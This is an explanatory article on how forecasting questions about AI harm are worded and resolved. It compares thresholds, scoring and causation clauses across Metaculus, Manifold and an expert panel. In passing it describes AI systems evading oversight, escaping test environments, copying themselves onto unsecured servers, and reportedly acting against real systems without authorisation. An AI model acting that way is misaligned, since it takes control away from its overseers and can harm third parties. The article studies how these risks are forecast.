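# How forecasting questions about AI catastrophes, serious incidents and dangerous capabilities are written and resolved

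## The parts of a forecasting question about AI harm

A forecasting question is a question about the future that comes with written rules, called resolution criteria, for deciding the answer later. Resolving the question means applying those rules once the facts are known. Forecasters answer with a probability, or with a number or date if the question is how much or when. Many forecasting questions now concern harm from AI, such as whether it will kill a given number of people, cause a given loss, escape its operators' control, or become able to help someone build a weapon.

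Several kinds of organisation ask forecasting questions about AI harm. One is Metaculus, a website that collects users' probabilities and publishes a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract because, if two careful readers understand the text differently, one of them will get a bad score through no fault of their own, and the pooled forecast will mix answers to two different questions. Only Metaculus administrators can resolve a question, and they do not have to choose yes or no. They resolve it as ambiguous when nobody can establish what happened, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question does not cover them.

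Manifold is a prediction market that runs on play money. Traders buy shares in "yes" or "no", and the price serves as a probability, so "yes" shares bought at 25% pay well if the event happens. The market's creator resolves it and may use their own judgement, though moderators overrule creators in exceptional cases. If the creator goes inactive and the outcome is unclear, three moderators can settle the market if they all agree. Otherwise they cancel it and traders get their stakes back.

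Research groups also run survey panels, which put the same questions to chosen experts and pay them for their time.

Metaculus' *Question writing and submission guidelines* recommend the clairvoyance test, devised by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. A question passes if someone who could see the future could say definitively whether its criteria came true. One of the guidelines' examples of a question that has trouble passing is whether an AI will "exhibit a goal not supplied by its human creators". A clairvoyant could watch the next decade and still not know what to count as a goal. The guidelines suggest asking several narrower questions instead. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will AI cause a major catastrophic event that kills millions of people* (2025), a question put up for review, is even less clear. Its whole description is a link to a CNN story, with no definition of "cause" and no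 indication of who would decide.

The standard way to grade a probability is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, (*p* − *o*)², where *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better, and a forecast of 25% scores 0.0625 if the event does not happen and 0.5625 if it does. Someone who believes the chance is *q* but reports *p* has an expected score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is smallest when *p* equals *q*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they believe. The score is much less useful for rare disasters. If no disaster happens, forecasters who said 1% and 0.1% both score almost exactly zero, although one thought the danger ten times greater. Some outcomes would also leave nobody alive to score the forecasts. Manifold's *Guidance for running a market* gives "Will all humans die by AI" as an example of a market that can never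 resolve.

### One question taken apart

Manifold's market *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, which asks whether such an incident will do more than $100 million in damage in 2026, stood at 25% in early May of that year. According to a label on the market, an AI wrote its description. The criteria have six parts.

| Part | What the criteria require |
|---|---|
| Event | An AI system "loses control": it acts in ways its developers did not intend, evades human oversight, or behaves autonomously in harmful ways |
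| Threshold | More than $100 million in quantifiable damage, which may be financial loss, damage to property or infrastructure, or harm from disrupted markets |
| Causal clause | The AI "directly causes" the damage, and the damage is "directly attributable" to its uncontrolled behaviour |
| Exclusions | Smaller losses, systems that operated as designed (even harmfully), and misuse by humans |
| Deadline | The incident happens in 2026, and public documentation of it exists by 31 December 2026 |
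| Resolution sources | Incident databases, regulatory filings, court documents, financial disclosures and major news outlets |

The event is the weakest part of the question. Its three descriptions are joined by "or", so any one of them is enough, and the first is extremely broad because every software bug is behaviour the developers did not intend. One commenter had a rogue AI in mind, and found it hard to imagine a $100 million incident without an AI autonomous enough to install itself permanently on unsecured servers. On a literal reading, a $100 million loss caused by a bad update to a pricing algorithm would also count.

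The market's damage threshold is hard to apply to an example in its own background section, a hallucinated chatbot answer that erased $100 billion in shareholder value within hours. If a fall in share price counts as damage, the loss was a thousand times the required sum. The phrase "financial losses" suggests that it does count, but the description also lists hallucinations among the things that usually fall short of "true loss of control", so a trader can find support for either answer.

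The causal clause depends on the word "directly", which is never defined. If an AI agent deletes an airline's crew schedules and most of the cost comes from the staff botching the recovery, it is unclear how much of the cost should be attributed to the agent. Manifold's *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* adds a but-for test, under which the incident must be one that would not have happened without the AI. That test establishes whether the agent was necessary, but not how to divide the cost.

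A case can fit both the definition of the event and one of the exclusions. For example, a trading agent built to maximise profit might do so by crashing a market. The question would resolve no because the agent was operating as designed, but also yes because it acted in a way its developers never intended. The misuse exclusion is similarly unclear if a criminal hijacks an agent that then goes well beyond the criminal's instructions.

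The deadline could turn a real incident into a "no". Companies and courts can take months to put a figure on a loss, so an accident in December might have no documented cost by New Year's Eve. Database entries trail events too. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, counted 148 additions to the AI Incident Database, one of the market's named sources, between the start of May and the end of July. An incident from the last week of the year would probably have to rely on the press. (The start of the window caused confusion as well: a trader had to ask whether incidents from before the market opened would count. They do.)

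The list of sources has no order of priority, so if a newspaper reports a loss of $150 million and the company admits to $60 million in a filing, the creator has to choose between them. Manifold's *Major company suffers serious damage from AI agent in 2026?* handles this better. It has numbered conditions, including that the company was worth over $10 billion beforehand, and requires a "preponderance of the evidence" for all of them, the civil-court standard of more likely than not. Someone still has to judge the evidence, but traders know how sure that person needs to be.

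### Harm, events and capabilities

The $100 million market is about harm that has happened, so someone has to add up the toll. Manifold's *Will AI be blamed for ≥1,000 deaths by end of 2035?* is also about harm that has happened, but the word "blamed" means that it resolves on what an official body or a major news organisation reports that AI did. This makes the market much easier to settle, but it can also count a mistaken report and miss a true case that nobody reported.

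Other questions ask whether an event happened, regardless of how much damage it did. An AI system might break out of a test environment and access computers without permission, but do no measurable damage. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026) describes three incidents in which OpenAI and Anthropic models crossed their boundaries and acted against real systems without specific authorisation, including one involving the AI company Hugging Face. A question about escapes could resolve yes on such a case even if the $100 million market did not. The question writer must specify exactly where the boundary lay and who had authorised what, but doesn't have to count losses.

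A third kind of question is about capability, meaning what a system could do if someone let it or asked it to. These questions are resolved by test results, so the answer may be "yes" years before any harm, or without harm ever following. In a harmless example, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, asked how well AI would score on FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems. Epoch AI, the benchmark's developer, supplies the score. If it stops publishing credible results, the researchers decide with advice from at least three outside experts. Evidence that a model had trained on the problems can change or void the answer. A question about pathogens or cyberattacks needs the same provisions, plus a test that someone can run without causing the harm.

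A probability for one of these kinds is a poor guide to the probabilities of the others. Someone could, without contradiction, assign a 90% probability to a dangerous capability, 60% to an escape and 2% to a mass-casualty event.

### Conditional forecasts

Some questions ask for a conditional forecast, which is a probability given on the assumption that some other event happens. Metaculus writes these questions in pairs. Forecasters estimate the chance of one event assuming that a second event happens, and again assuming that it does not. Once the second event is settled, Metaculus annuls the question whose assumption turned out to be false, so the forecasts on that question are never scored and nobody learns how accurate they were.

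The usual mistake in quoting a conditional forecast is to leave out the condition. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of some disaster at 8% if AI progress is rapid and 4% if it isn't, and gives rapid progress a 25% chance. Their overall probability is 0.25 × 8% + 0.75 × 4%, or 5%. A headline that gave the chance of disaster as 8% would overstate their estimate by 60%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) used conditions of this sort for cybercrime. The median expert expected losses reported to the FBI in 2031 to reach $46 billion if AI progress through 2030 is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid. The $24 billion difference is not necessarily the effect of rapid progress alone, because a world with rapid progress would probably also differ in its investment, politics and defences. The institute claims only that such comparisons "partially identify"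 the added risk.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

Those forecasts come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which the Forecasting Research Institute launched in June 2025. LEAP supplies many of the expert probabilities in this field. Murphy and colleagues report that 339 experts took part in its first three surveys: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The surveys also included 60 superforecasters (generalists with unusually accurate records in past forecasting tournaments) and about 1,400 members of the American public.

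People who volunteer for such a panel may differ from those who decline. Among the experts who answered, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of top AI labs were underrepresented, making up 8% of those who answered and 18% of those invited. The researchers reweighted the answers to correct for these imbalances and found that it made little difference.

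Each survey, or wave, has five or six questions, and the panel sees the resolution criteria before answering. If good data will be available, the institute scores forecasts against it, using the Brier score for probabilities. If not, the panel will estimate the true value on the resolution date, and that estimate becomes the answer. This allows questions that no data source could resolve, but it means that some experts' forecasts are scored against expert opinion.

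Wave 9, which ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026, covered major risks: an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does damage above a set sum, a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity, cybercrime losses, democratic backsliding, and government limits on AI releases. On 12 June, two days after the wave closed, the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count as a limit on AI releases because LEAP had asked when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict a system's *initial public release* on safety grounds, and both models were already out.

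Even professionals make mistakes in wording. The institute dropped a question about AI in schools after respondents read it in opposite ways. It also reported in its November 2025 paper that the average expert saw a 23% chance of "rapid" AI progress by 2030. It had asked respondents what *percentage of panellists* would pick "rapid" as the best description in 2030, which is a different quantity. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance, and expects 80% of the panel to pick "rapid" if it happens and 10% if it doesn't, should answer 24%. With less faith in the panel's judgement, the same person might answer 35%. The institute corrected the text after readers objected, but nobody can tell which question each respondent had in mind.

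### Where the probabilities go

Slips like these matter more because the forecasts are meant for people other than forecasters. Murphy and colleagues built LEAP with policymakers in mind. Legislators and AI companies also set their own definitions and thresholds, which a forecast can inform only if its wording matches theirs. California's SB 53, for example, requires frontier developers to report a defined class of "critical safety incidents", and developers' safety frameworks set capability thresholds that trigger stronger safeguards.

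In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic outcomes on current trajectories, and the initiative concludes that such risks call for stronger controls, enforceable rules and international coordination. An outcome counted as catastrophic if it involved more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in damage, or a "civilization-scale" intangible harm such as the collapse of privacy. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported the figures for a general audience, with dangerous AI capabilities highest at 21.5%. The article included the definition and the condition that companies stay on their current course, but a reader who remembers only "catastrophe, 21.5%" will probably picture the million deaths, even though the figure also covers futures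 in which nobody dies.

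## Death and damage thresholds

In the MIT study, an outcome counts as a catastrophe if it reaches either a set number of deaths or a set sum of money. Most questions about AI harm have a threshold of this kind. A few use money alone. Two Metaculus users, dschwarz and will_aldred (2023), asked in *Will an infrastructure disaster costing >$1B in a G20 country* whether people would widely attribute such a disaster to an AI cyberattack before 2025. The community gave it a 1% chance, and it resolved no. Other questions count only deaths. Death thresholds range from 50 people to a tenth of humanity, or about 830 million.

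### From 50 deaths to a million

In Wave 9 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that an AI-driven event would cause at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. The median expert said 62%, the median superforecaster 70% and the general public 35%. Forecasters most often expected the harm to come from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or from cyberattacks. Military systems came next, followed by transport accidents and people deliberately using AI as a weapon.

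The institute also asked when the event would happen, assuming that it does. Experts and superforecasters both gave a 50% chance that it would come by 2035 and 25% that it would come by 2031. Multiplying by the chance that the event happens at all gives experts 0.62 × 50%, or 31%, by 2035, and about 16% by 2031. For superforecasters it gives 35% and about 18%. (Multiplying medians is only a rough guide, because the person with the median answer to one question may not have the median answer to the other.)

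Questions with a threshold of 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage get much higher probabilities. In autumn 2025, Manifold traders gave such an incident a 71% chance by the end of 2030. At about the same time, Metaculus users gave an 80% chance to an AI malfunction doing that much harm before 2032. The lower dollar threshold, a hundredth of LEAP's, doesn't fully explain the difference. Metaculus users also gave a 40% chance, up from 25% early that year, to a malfunction that kills 1,000 people or does $200 billion in damage by the same date. That is more than twice the probability for LEAP's question, which has lower thresholds for both deaths and damage and doesn't require a malfunction. So Metaculus users and LEAP's forecasters must disagree about how dangerous AI is, or about what counts as AI causing harm.

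Forecasts for a million deaths vary even more. Samotsvety (2024), a group of forecasters with a strong record, published members' comments alongside their estimates. One member gave a 40% chance of artificial superintelligence within ten years, a 70% chance of a million deaths due to AI if it arrives, and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Together these give a 40% chance of a million deaths due to AI (0.4 × 70% + 0.6 × 20%). The member assumed that wars fought with AI count, but in another comment a member said it was unclear whether wars caused by AI belonged in the AI row. In a third, a member described oscillating between 0.2% and 20%.

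In a Manifold market on when a rogue AI will cause at least a million deaths, the prices for successive dates add up to a 36% chance before 2050 and 78% before 2100. Only eight people had traded, so these numbers deserve very little weight.

### A tenth of humanity

A global catastrophe is usually defined as one that kills at least 10% of the world's population within five years. Extinction and existential catastrophe are defined separately. Metaculus has used the 10% threshold since 2018, in a set of questions about what might cause such a catastrophe. Tamay's *Ragnarök Question Series* asks whether AI would be the cause if one occurred. In 2024 the median forecast, from 368 forecasters, was 35%, and by early 2025 it had risen to 40%. Forecasters on a companion question gave a 33% chance of a catastrophe from any cause this century. Multiplying that by the 40% gives about a 13% chance of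 a catastrophe caused by AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022, used the same threshold. The median expert gave a 20% chance of a catastrophe from any cause by 2100 and the median superforecaster gave 9%, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. For a catastrophe caused by AI, Digital Watch's *Why are superforecasters more optimistic than experts on the AI apocalypse* reported that the figures were 12% for AI experts and 2.1% for superforecasters.

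In Wave 9, LEAP asked about an AI catastrophe under two assumptions about AI progress by 2030. In the slow scenario, AI is only a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid scenario it matches or surpasses the best humans at cognitive and physical tasks. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026) gives LEAP's unconditional forecasts, along with forecasts from the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a dashboard that shows the median forecast of four leading AI models.

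| Chance of an AI-caused catastrophe | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP experts, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP experts, unconditional | 0.3% | 2% | 5% |
| LEAP experts, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| AIRO's AI models, September 2026 | 0.47% | 6% | 12.3% |
| Tournament superforecasters, 2022 | – | – | 2.1% |
| Tournament AI experts, 2022 | – | – | 12% |

The institute says rapid progress increases risk roughly fivefold, which is right for 2050 and 2100, but for 2030 the increase is more than twelvefold, from a tiny base. The median expert attributes about two-thirds of all catastrophic risk this century to AI if progress is rapid, and about 30% if it is slow.

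LEAP's experts give a 62% chance of an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050, and a 2% chance of an AI catastrophe that kills a tenth of humanity by then. Some of them expected smaller disasters to frighten governments into protective measures before anything reached the higher threshold.

Estimates of probabilities this small depend on how researchers ask for them. In a public survey for the tournament, people who answered in odds ("1 in …") gave estimates of extinction risk about six orders of magnitude lower than people who answered in percentages. One of the institute's employees thought experts and superforecasters would be less affected. That seems likely, but even a much smaller effect would be far larger than the difference between 0.3% and 1%.

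The definitions of a tenth of humanity also differ slightly. The Ragnarök series requires the population to fall by 10%, while LEAP takes everyone alive when a five-year period begins and requires more than a tenth of them to be dead when it ends. About 300 million people die in any five years anyway, so on a literal reading a sudden disaster would have to kill only about 530 million more to meet LEAP's definition, compared with 830 million for the Ragnarök series. This probably makes little difference to forecasts, because few scenarios fall between the two thresholds.

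### The price of a death

Dividing the sum of money in a threshold by the number of deaths gives an implied price per death, which varies enormously between thresholds. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the paper behind the MIT figures, has one of the lowest. Another low one comes from the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini, who asked for a number X such that AI causes X thousand deaths, or X billion dollars in damage, within three days. His question appears on Manifold as *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage*.

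| Question | Deaths | Damage | Price per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP, Wave 9 | 50 | $100 billion | $2 billion |
| Metaculus, higher threshold | 1,000 | $200 billion | $200 million |
| Metaculus, lower threshold | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| Manifold, losses or lost lives | 100 | $1 billion | $10 million |
| AIRO, one of several thresholds | 100,000 | $220 billion | $2.2 million |
| Carlini | 1,000 | $1 billion | $1 million |
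| MIT study | 1 million | $100 billion | $100,000 |

US government agencies also put a price on deaths when they weigh a regulation's costs against its benefits. This price, called the value of a statistical life, is based on what people will pay to reduce a small risk of dying. The Department of Transportation's figure for 2023 was $13.2 million. For example, if 100,000 people each paid $132 to avoid a one-in-100,000 risk of dying, they would together pay that much to prevent one expected death. By that figure, 100 deaths and $1 billion in damage are roughly equal harms, as are the 50 deaths or serious injuries and $1 billion in California's SB 53, which work out to $20 million per death or injury. LEAP's price per death is about 150 times the department's, and the MIT study's is less than a hundredth of it.

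The official value shows whether the two halves of a threshold are equally bad. Whatever that value is, an event reaches the money half first if it causes more damage per death than the price in the table.

An incident would reach LEAP's damage threshold before its death threshold only if it did more than $2 billion of damage for every death, so in practice the question mostly depends on whether 50 people die. NotPetya, the 2017 cyberattack often called the costliest in history, did an estimated $10 billion in damage. An AI-driven attack of that size would do ten times the damage needed to meet a $1 billion threshold. It would fall far short of LEAP's damage threshold, so it would count there only if it also killed enough people, for instance by shutting down hospitals.

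In the MIT study, almost any disaster would reach the $100 billion damage threshold before the threshold of a million deaths. Together, the thresholds work out to $100,000 per death, and even Covid-19 cost the world economy far more than that for each person it killed. According to MIT FutureTech's *Severity likelihood heatmap*, experts were also to use the highest severity level when several types of harm were possible. A 10% chance of "catastrophe" in that study is therefore mainly a forecast about economic damage and intangible harms.

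This also means that LEAP's question and Manifold's can each resolve yes when the other resolves no. Suppose an AI error brings down an airliner, killing 60 people and doing $200 million in other damage. LEAP's question would resolve yes, but Manifold's would resolve no because its criteria count each death as $10 million, which brings the total to only $800 million. A NotPetya-sized attack with no deaths would resolve Manifold's question yes and LEAP's no.

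Counting deaths as money has an advantage over a simple "or" because both kinds of harm count toward one total. With another $200 million in damage, the same crash would reach Manifold's $1 billion threshold. Under Metaculus' "or" wording, a disaster with 99 deaths and $990 million in damage would meet neither threshold.

### One event or a running total

The criteria for Manifold's $1 billion market explicitly rule out adding up several incidents. Manifold's market on whether AI will be blamed for 1,000 deaths by the end of 2035 is less strict, because its original text allows "one incident or a clearly linked chain of incidents". In December 2025, a trader asked whether a large fleet of driverless cars that was safer than human drivers would count if its occasional fatal crashes eventually added up to 1,000 deaths. The market's creator said yes, although it is hard to see how crashes in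 different cities and years are "clearly linked".

The answer makes it much easier for the market to resolve yes. About 40,000 people die on US roads each year. If driverless cars did a tenth of the driving and were five times as safe as human drivers, they would kill about 800 people a year and reach 1,000 deaths in fifteen months. They would also save about 3,200 lives a year. The market could then resolve yes even though roads had become much safer, provided that an official report or a newspaper blamed the AI for the deaths. The creator did not expect driverless cars to kill many people, and only six traders set the 73% price, so it is unclear how much of that price, if any, reflects this possibility.

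Carlini's question also adds up all deaths for which a driverless car is at fault, but only within the three days. Even if driverless cars caused every US road death, the three-day total would be about 330. The short window excludes most deaths that accumulate slowly, so nobody has to decide which crashes are linked.

Whether deaths are counted per incident or added together also matters for more ordinary accidents. When the Metaculus question about 100 deaths was still a draft, a commenter in *What could small scale disasters from AI look like* brought up MCAS, the Boeing flight-control software involved in two crashes of the 737 MAX. The comment was about how much AI such a system would need to count. The crashes killed 189 and 157 people. Each would pass a threshold of 100 deaths on its own, but they would pass a threshold of 300 only if the deaths were added together.

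AIRO forecasts cumulative harm from AI-related incidents, so its probabilities for 100,000 deaths should be higher than those for a single disaster that kills as many people. Manifold's market on a million deaths from a rogue AI adds separate incidents together only if they fall within 365 days of each other.

Running totals are especially awkward when they include money. PPC Land's *How AI could damage the planet and break society before 2030* quotes one of the MIT study's panellists, who called the question "severely flawed" because substantial harm had already happened. The panellist gave the example of 200 graphic designers on $50,000 a year who lose a year's work to generative AI, and with it $10 million in total income. At that rate, two million such people would lose $100 billion, enough to count as a "catastrophe" even if the rest of the economy gained more than they lost.

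### Time windows, injuries and inflation

A question that counts deaths over a short window can miss most of the deaths from a disaster that unfolds over months. The World Health Organization estimated that the Covid-19 pandemic caused about 14.9 million excess deaths in 2020 and 2021, or roughly 20,000 a day. If an engineered virus killed people at the same rate, about 60,000 deaths would fall within the three-day window of Carlini's question. Under the rogue-AI market's 365-day window, the count would pass a million in less than two months.

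Including injuries has the opposite effect, because many disasters injure far more people than they kill. The 1995 sarin attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people and injured more than a thousand. A similar attack with AI's help would not reach LEAP's 50 deaths, but it might reach a threshold of 50 people dead or seriously injured. AIRO's thresholds also count illness and injury, treating a sufficient amount of either as equivalent to a given number of deaths.

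Over a long period, inflation lowers the real value of any threshold set in money, a problem that death thresholds do not have. The Metaculus questions avoid this by specifying 2021 dollars, so $1 billion in the criteria is about $1.2 billion at 2026 prices. Without such a clause, a threshold of $100 billion would be worth about $62 billion in today's money by 2050, assuming 2% inflation.

### Ladders that contradict themselves

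If two questions have the same deadline and otherwise identical criteria, the probability that AI kills at least 10,000 people can't be higher than the probability that it kills at least 1,000, because any outcome that meets the higher threshold also meets the lower one. In early 2025, however, a series of Manifold markets by the user Scrooge McDuck gave a 56% probability that AI would kill at least 10,000 people before 2029, and a 55% probability that it would kill at least 1,000.

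A trader could have profited from these prices without any opinion about AI. Buying "yes" on 1,000 deaths at 55 and "no" on 10,000 deaths at 44 would have cost 99 in total. The "no" would pay 100 if fewer than 1,000 people died, the "yes" would pay 100 if 10,000 or more died, and both would pay if the toll fell in between. But the guaranteed profit was only 1, and the play money might have been tied up for almost four years, which is probably why nobody made the trade. Each market had fewer than 15 traders.

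Another Manifold market, on a million deaths *or* $100 billion in damage before 2030, gave a higher probability at the time than the one on 100,000 deaths before 2029. The two don't contradict each other, because the million-death market had an extra year, could resolve yes without any deaths, and included deliberate misuse.

Prices can also satisfy the rule and still be implausible. In mid-2025, the Manifold market on $1 billion of losses gave a 53% chance of an incident by the end of 2028, 55% by the end of 2029 and 71% by the end of 2030. Those prices imply a 2% chance of the first incident coming in 2029 and a 16% chance of it coming in 2030, with no apparent reason for the jump. By autumn the prices were 54%, 62% and 71%, which is much more plausible.

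The simplest remedy is to show forecasters all the thresholds at once. A question that was up for review at the time of Metaculus' *Forecast 2025 With Future Perfect* tournament listed five thresholds on the same page, from 100 to 1 million deaths caused by a rogue AI before 2050. Carlini's question goes further by having traders divide 100% between ranges of harm. The chance of exceeding a threshold is the sum of the probabilities for the ranges above it, so a higher threshold cannot get a higher probability than a lower one.

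Averages calculated from such ranges can be misleading. Traders on the Manifold version put 64% on fewer than 100 deaths (or less than $100 million in damage), yet the site displayed an expected toll of 142,000 deaths or $142 billion. Nearly all of that came from the 5% on the open-ended top range, "100+ thousand", which would have to average about 2.8 million deaths to produce such a total. Because the market had only three traders and the top range had no upper limit, the expected toll reflects the value the site used for that range more than it reflects the risk from AI.

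## Attributing harm to AI rather than to human misuse or other causes

Two questions with similar thresholds can resolve differently after the same disaster. Suppose a power company lets an AI run part of the grid and skips the regular human checks that its contract requires, and 100 people die when the AI makes a mistake. When a trader asked about missed checks of this kind on Manifold's market about $1 billion in losses or 100 deaths, the creator called it "a clear YES". A Metaculus question with almost the same threshold, about an event "precipitated by AI malfunction", would resolve no because its criteria exclude disasters that result from human negligence, such as a failure to monitor the AI properly.

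The difference is in the causal clause, the part of the criteria that says what AI must have had to do with the harm.

### Five causal clauses

The Metaculus user lbiii (2024) asked whether AI will cause the human population to fall below 5,000 before 2100. Forecasters gave it a 2% chance in October 2025. The question uses a but-for test with a time limit: the event must have been impossible or extremely unlikely without the substantial involvement of AI in the year before it. The question comes from *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024), a study of which nearer events would most change people's forecasts of extinction. The study itself required AI to be "a proximate cause" of the fall in population. But-for causation and proximate cause are different legal tests, so forecasts from the website and the study may not be comparable.

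Tamay's Ragnarök question counts a catastrophe "resulting principally from the deployment of some artificial intelligence system(s)", but its title refers to an AI "failure-mode". A war in which autonomous weapons worked as intended could result principally from the deployment of AI without any AI having failed. An AI that escaped from a laboratory during testing would be a failure, but it would not have been deployed.

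Manifold's *Thousands of deaths / billions of dollars in damage caused by AI systems*, which copies Nicholas Carlini's wording, requires AI to be "the primary cause", meaning roughly that it is legally or morally to blame. If a bridge designed by an AI collapses and no human reviewed the design, the deaths count, but if an engineer approved the design knowing that the AI makes mistakes, the engineer is at fault. *You should forecast the future of AI* (Carlini, 2024) also defines an "AI system" as one that acts without human input, so a human in the loop might disqualify a case before blame is considered.

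The Metaculus malfunction clause requires an AI to behave unexpectedly, and excludes disasters caused by human orders or negligence. A strict reading would exclude most industrial accidents, because investigators nearly always find that somebody skipped a check. The 80% forecast is hard to reconcile with that reading, so many forecasters are probably reading the clause loosely. Manifold's rogue-AI market is stricter. It counts deaths only if the operators could not reasonably have predicted what the AI did, and excludes them if the operators knew of the risk and ignored it. Oddly, this means a developer's careful report on a danger would be evidence for resolving the market "no" if that danger later killed a million people.

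In Wave 9 of LEAP, the Forecasting Research Institute asked about a catastrophe "directly caused by AI". "Directly" could mean that no human acted between the AI and the harm, or only that the AI's part was large and obvious. Manifold's $1 billion market requires a "direct consequence" of the AI's decisions, actions or output, and its creator has had to choose between such readings in the comments. By the creator's rulings, a disaster counts if someone tells an AI to cause it and leaves the planning to the AI, but not if the person does the planning and uses the AI as a research assistant. A terrorist attack with an ordinary bomb built with ChatGPT's help doesn't count either, because the terrorists could have used a manual, but it would count if ChatGPT invented a new type of bomb that made a much bigger explosion.

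Small differences in wording can change which deaths count. One of McCaslin and colleagues' questions counts 100 deaths unless later analyses attribute them "entirely to human error/malice". Under that wording, deaths involving a negligent operator still count if the AI was also at fault, whereas Metaculus' wording would exclude them. Another question was based on an expert's description of 10,000 deaths from an accident or a "malicious actor (including the AI itself)". The finished question requires only that AI "is the cause of death of 10,000 people" within a year. The expert clearly meant to include deaths from misuse, but a forecaster who saw only the finished question would have to guess whether misuse counts.

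### Tests of causation

Most lawyers start with the but-for test, but on its own it counts far too many causes, since a murder would not have happened but for the murderer's grandparents. AI may soon be almost as hard to exclude as a cause. Some LEAP forecasters argued that AI is becoming so entangled with every route to catastrophe that they could hardly imagine one without it. Others disagreed, expecting the main non-AI dangers to remain dangerous on their own. If the first group is right, a but-for clause will come close to counting every catastrophe, and resolution will depend mostly on how "substantial" is interpreted.

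The test also depends on what would have happened without AI, which nobody can observe. Suppose that AI-generated disinformation raised the chance of a war from 20% to 60%, and the war happened. Out of every 60 such wars, 20 would have happened anyway, so the chance that AI made the difference is 40/60, or 67%. Under the question's text, a judge who applies the civil standard of more likely than not could conclude that the war would not have occurred without AI, which satisfies lbiii's clause. Under the same text, another judge could resolve the question no because a 20% chance is not "extremely unlikely".

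The but-for test has more trouble with overdetermination, where either of two causes would have been enough to produce the harm. In the textbook example, two fires merge and burn down a house that either would have destroyed alone. Neither fire was necessary, so the test absurdly implies that neither caused the loss. In 1920 Minnesota's supreme court dealt with a case of this kind by asking whether a railway's fire was a substantial factor. Philosophers of law have a more exact test, which counts something as a cause if it was a necessary part of some set of conditions sufficient for the harm. Each fire passes, because that fire, the dry timber and the wind were together enough to burn down the house, and the timber and wind alone were not.

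Something similar could easily happen with AI. If an AI agent and a human gang each disable the same hospital's computers on the same night, neither would count as a cause under a but-for clause. The AI agent also wouldn't count under a clause that requires AI to be *the* primary cause. Manifold's market on 1,000 deaths requires only that AI be *a* primary cause, which allows for more than one.

Courts also need to limit which causes count, so they ask whether a cause was proximate, meaning close enough to the harm, and the harm foreseeable enough, for it to be fair to hold someone responsible. lbiii's one-year limit partly serves the same purpose, though more crudely. A date is easier to check than foreseeability, but the cut-off is arbitrary. If an AI designed a virus that took two years to reduce humanity to 5,000 people, a literal reader could say that AI had not been involved in the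 final year.

In law, a human decision that comes between an act and a harm often breaks the chain of causation. In 2007 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, quashed the manslaughter conviction of a man who had prepared a syringe of heroin for someone who injected himself and died. The user had acted freely and knew what he was doing, so the supplier had not caused the death. By that reasoning, a chatbot that explains how a poison works doesn't cause a poisoning. But a defendant can still be liable if they were supposed to guard against exactly what the other person did. In 1948 an English court made a decorator pay for what a thief stole from a client's house, because the decorator had gone out and left it unlocked. A chatbot that answers a poisoner's question it was supposed to refuse looks more like the decorator than the heroin supplier.

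### Six cases

The table applies the five clauses to six cases, assuming the harm is large enough to reach any threshold. "Split" means that reasonable judges could disagree. The fault-clause verdicts for driverless cars and reviewed code come from Carlini's own examples. The other verdicts are interpretations of the wording, and some are debatable.

| Case | But-for, within a year (lbiii) | Principally from deployment (Tamay) | Primary cause by fault (Carlini) | Malfunction, no orders or negligence (Metaculus) | Directly caused (LEAP) |
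|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning planned with a chatbot's help | Probably no | No | No | No | Probably no |
| Driverless fleet that kills fewer people than human drivers would | Split | Yes | Yes | Split | Yes |
| Suicide after long chatbot use | Split | Probably no | Split | Split | Split |
| Fatal bug in AI-written code that a human reviewed | Probably yes | Split | No | Split | Probably no |
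| Strike on a target that an AI chose and an officer approved | Probably yes | Split | Probably no | No | Split |
| November 2026 outage linked to patching flaws that AI found | Split | No | No | No | No |

No case qualifies under all five clauses. The poisoning comes closest to getting the same answer under every clause, but only if the poisoner could have found the same information in a toxicology textbook. If the chatbot supplied a step that the poisoner could not have found or worked out, the answer under the but-for clause becomes a probable yes, and the answer under the "directly" clause might also change, by analogy with the ruling on bombs. The answers under the other clauses remain no, because a human still gave the orders and deserves the blame.

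The result of the but-for test for the driverless fleet depends on whether the judge considers one crash or all of them. Any particular crash would not have happened without the AI, but more people would have died overall without it. The malfunction clause has a similar problem, because the operator doesn't expect any particular crash but may be able to predict the yearly total quite well.

Judges would disagree most about the suicide. Someone who follows the heroin case would treat it as the person's own act, although that argument is much weaker if the person was too ill or too young to choose freely. But Manifold's $1 billion market lists a chatbot that convinces 100 people to kill themselves as an example of what counts. The malfunction clause gives a perverse result. A chatbot that encourages suicide when its makers trained it to suggest a helpline has behaved unexpectedly. Yet emails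 showing that the company knew about the problem and did nothing would weaken the case for resolving the question yes, even as they strengthened the family's lawsuit, because they would show that the company was negligent.

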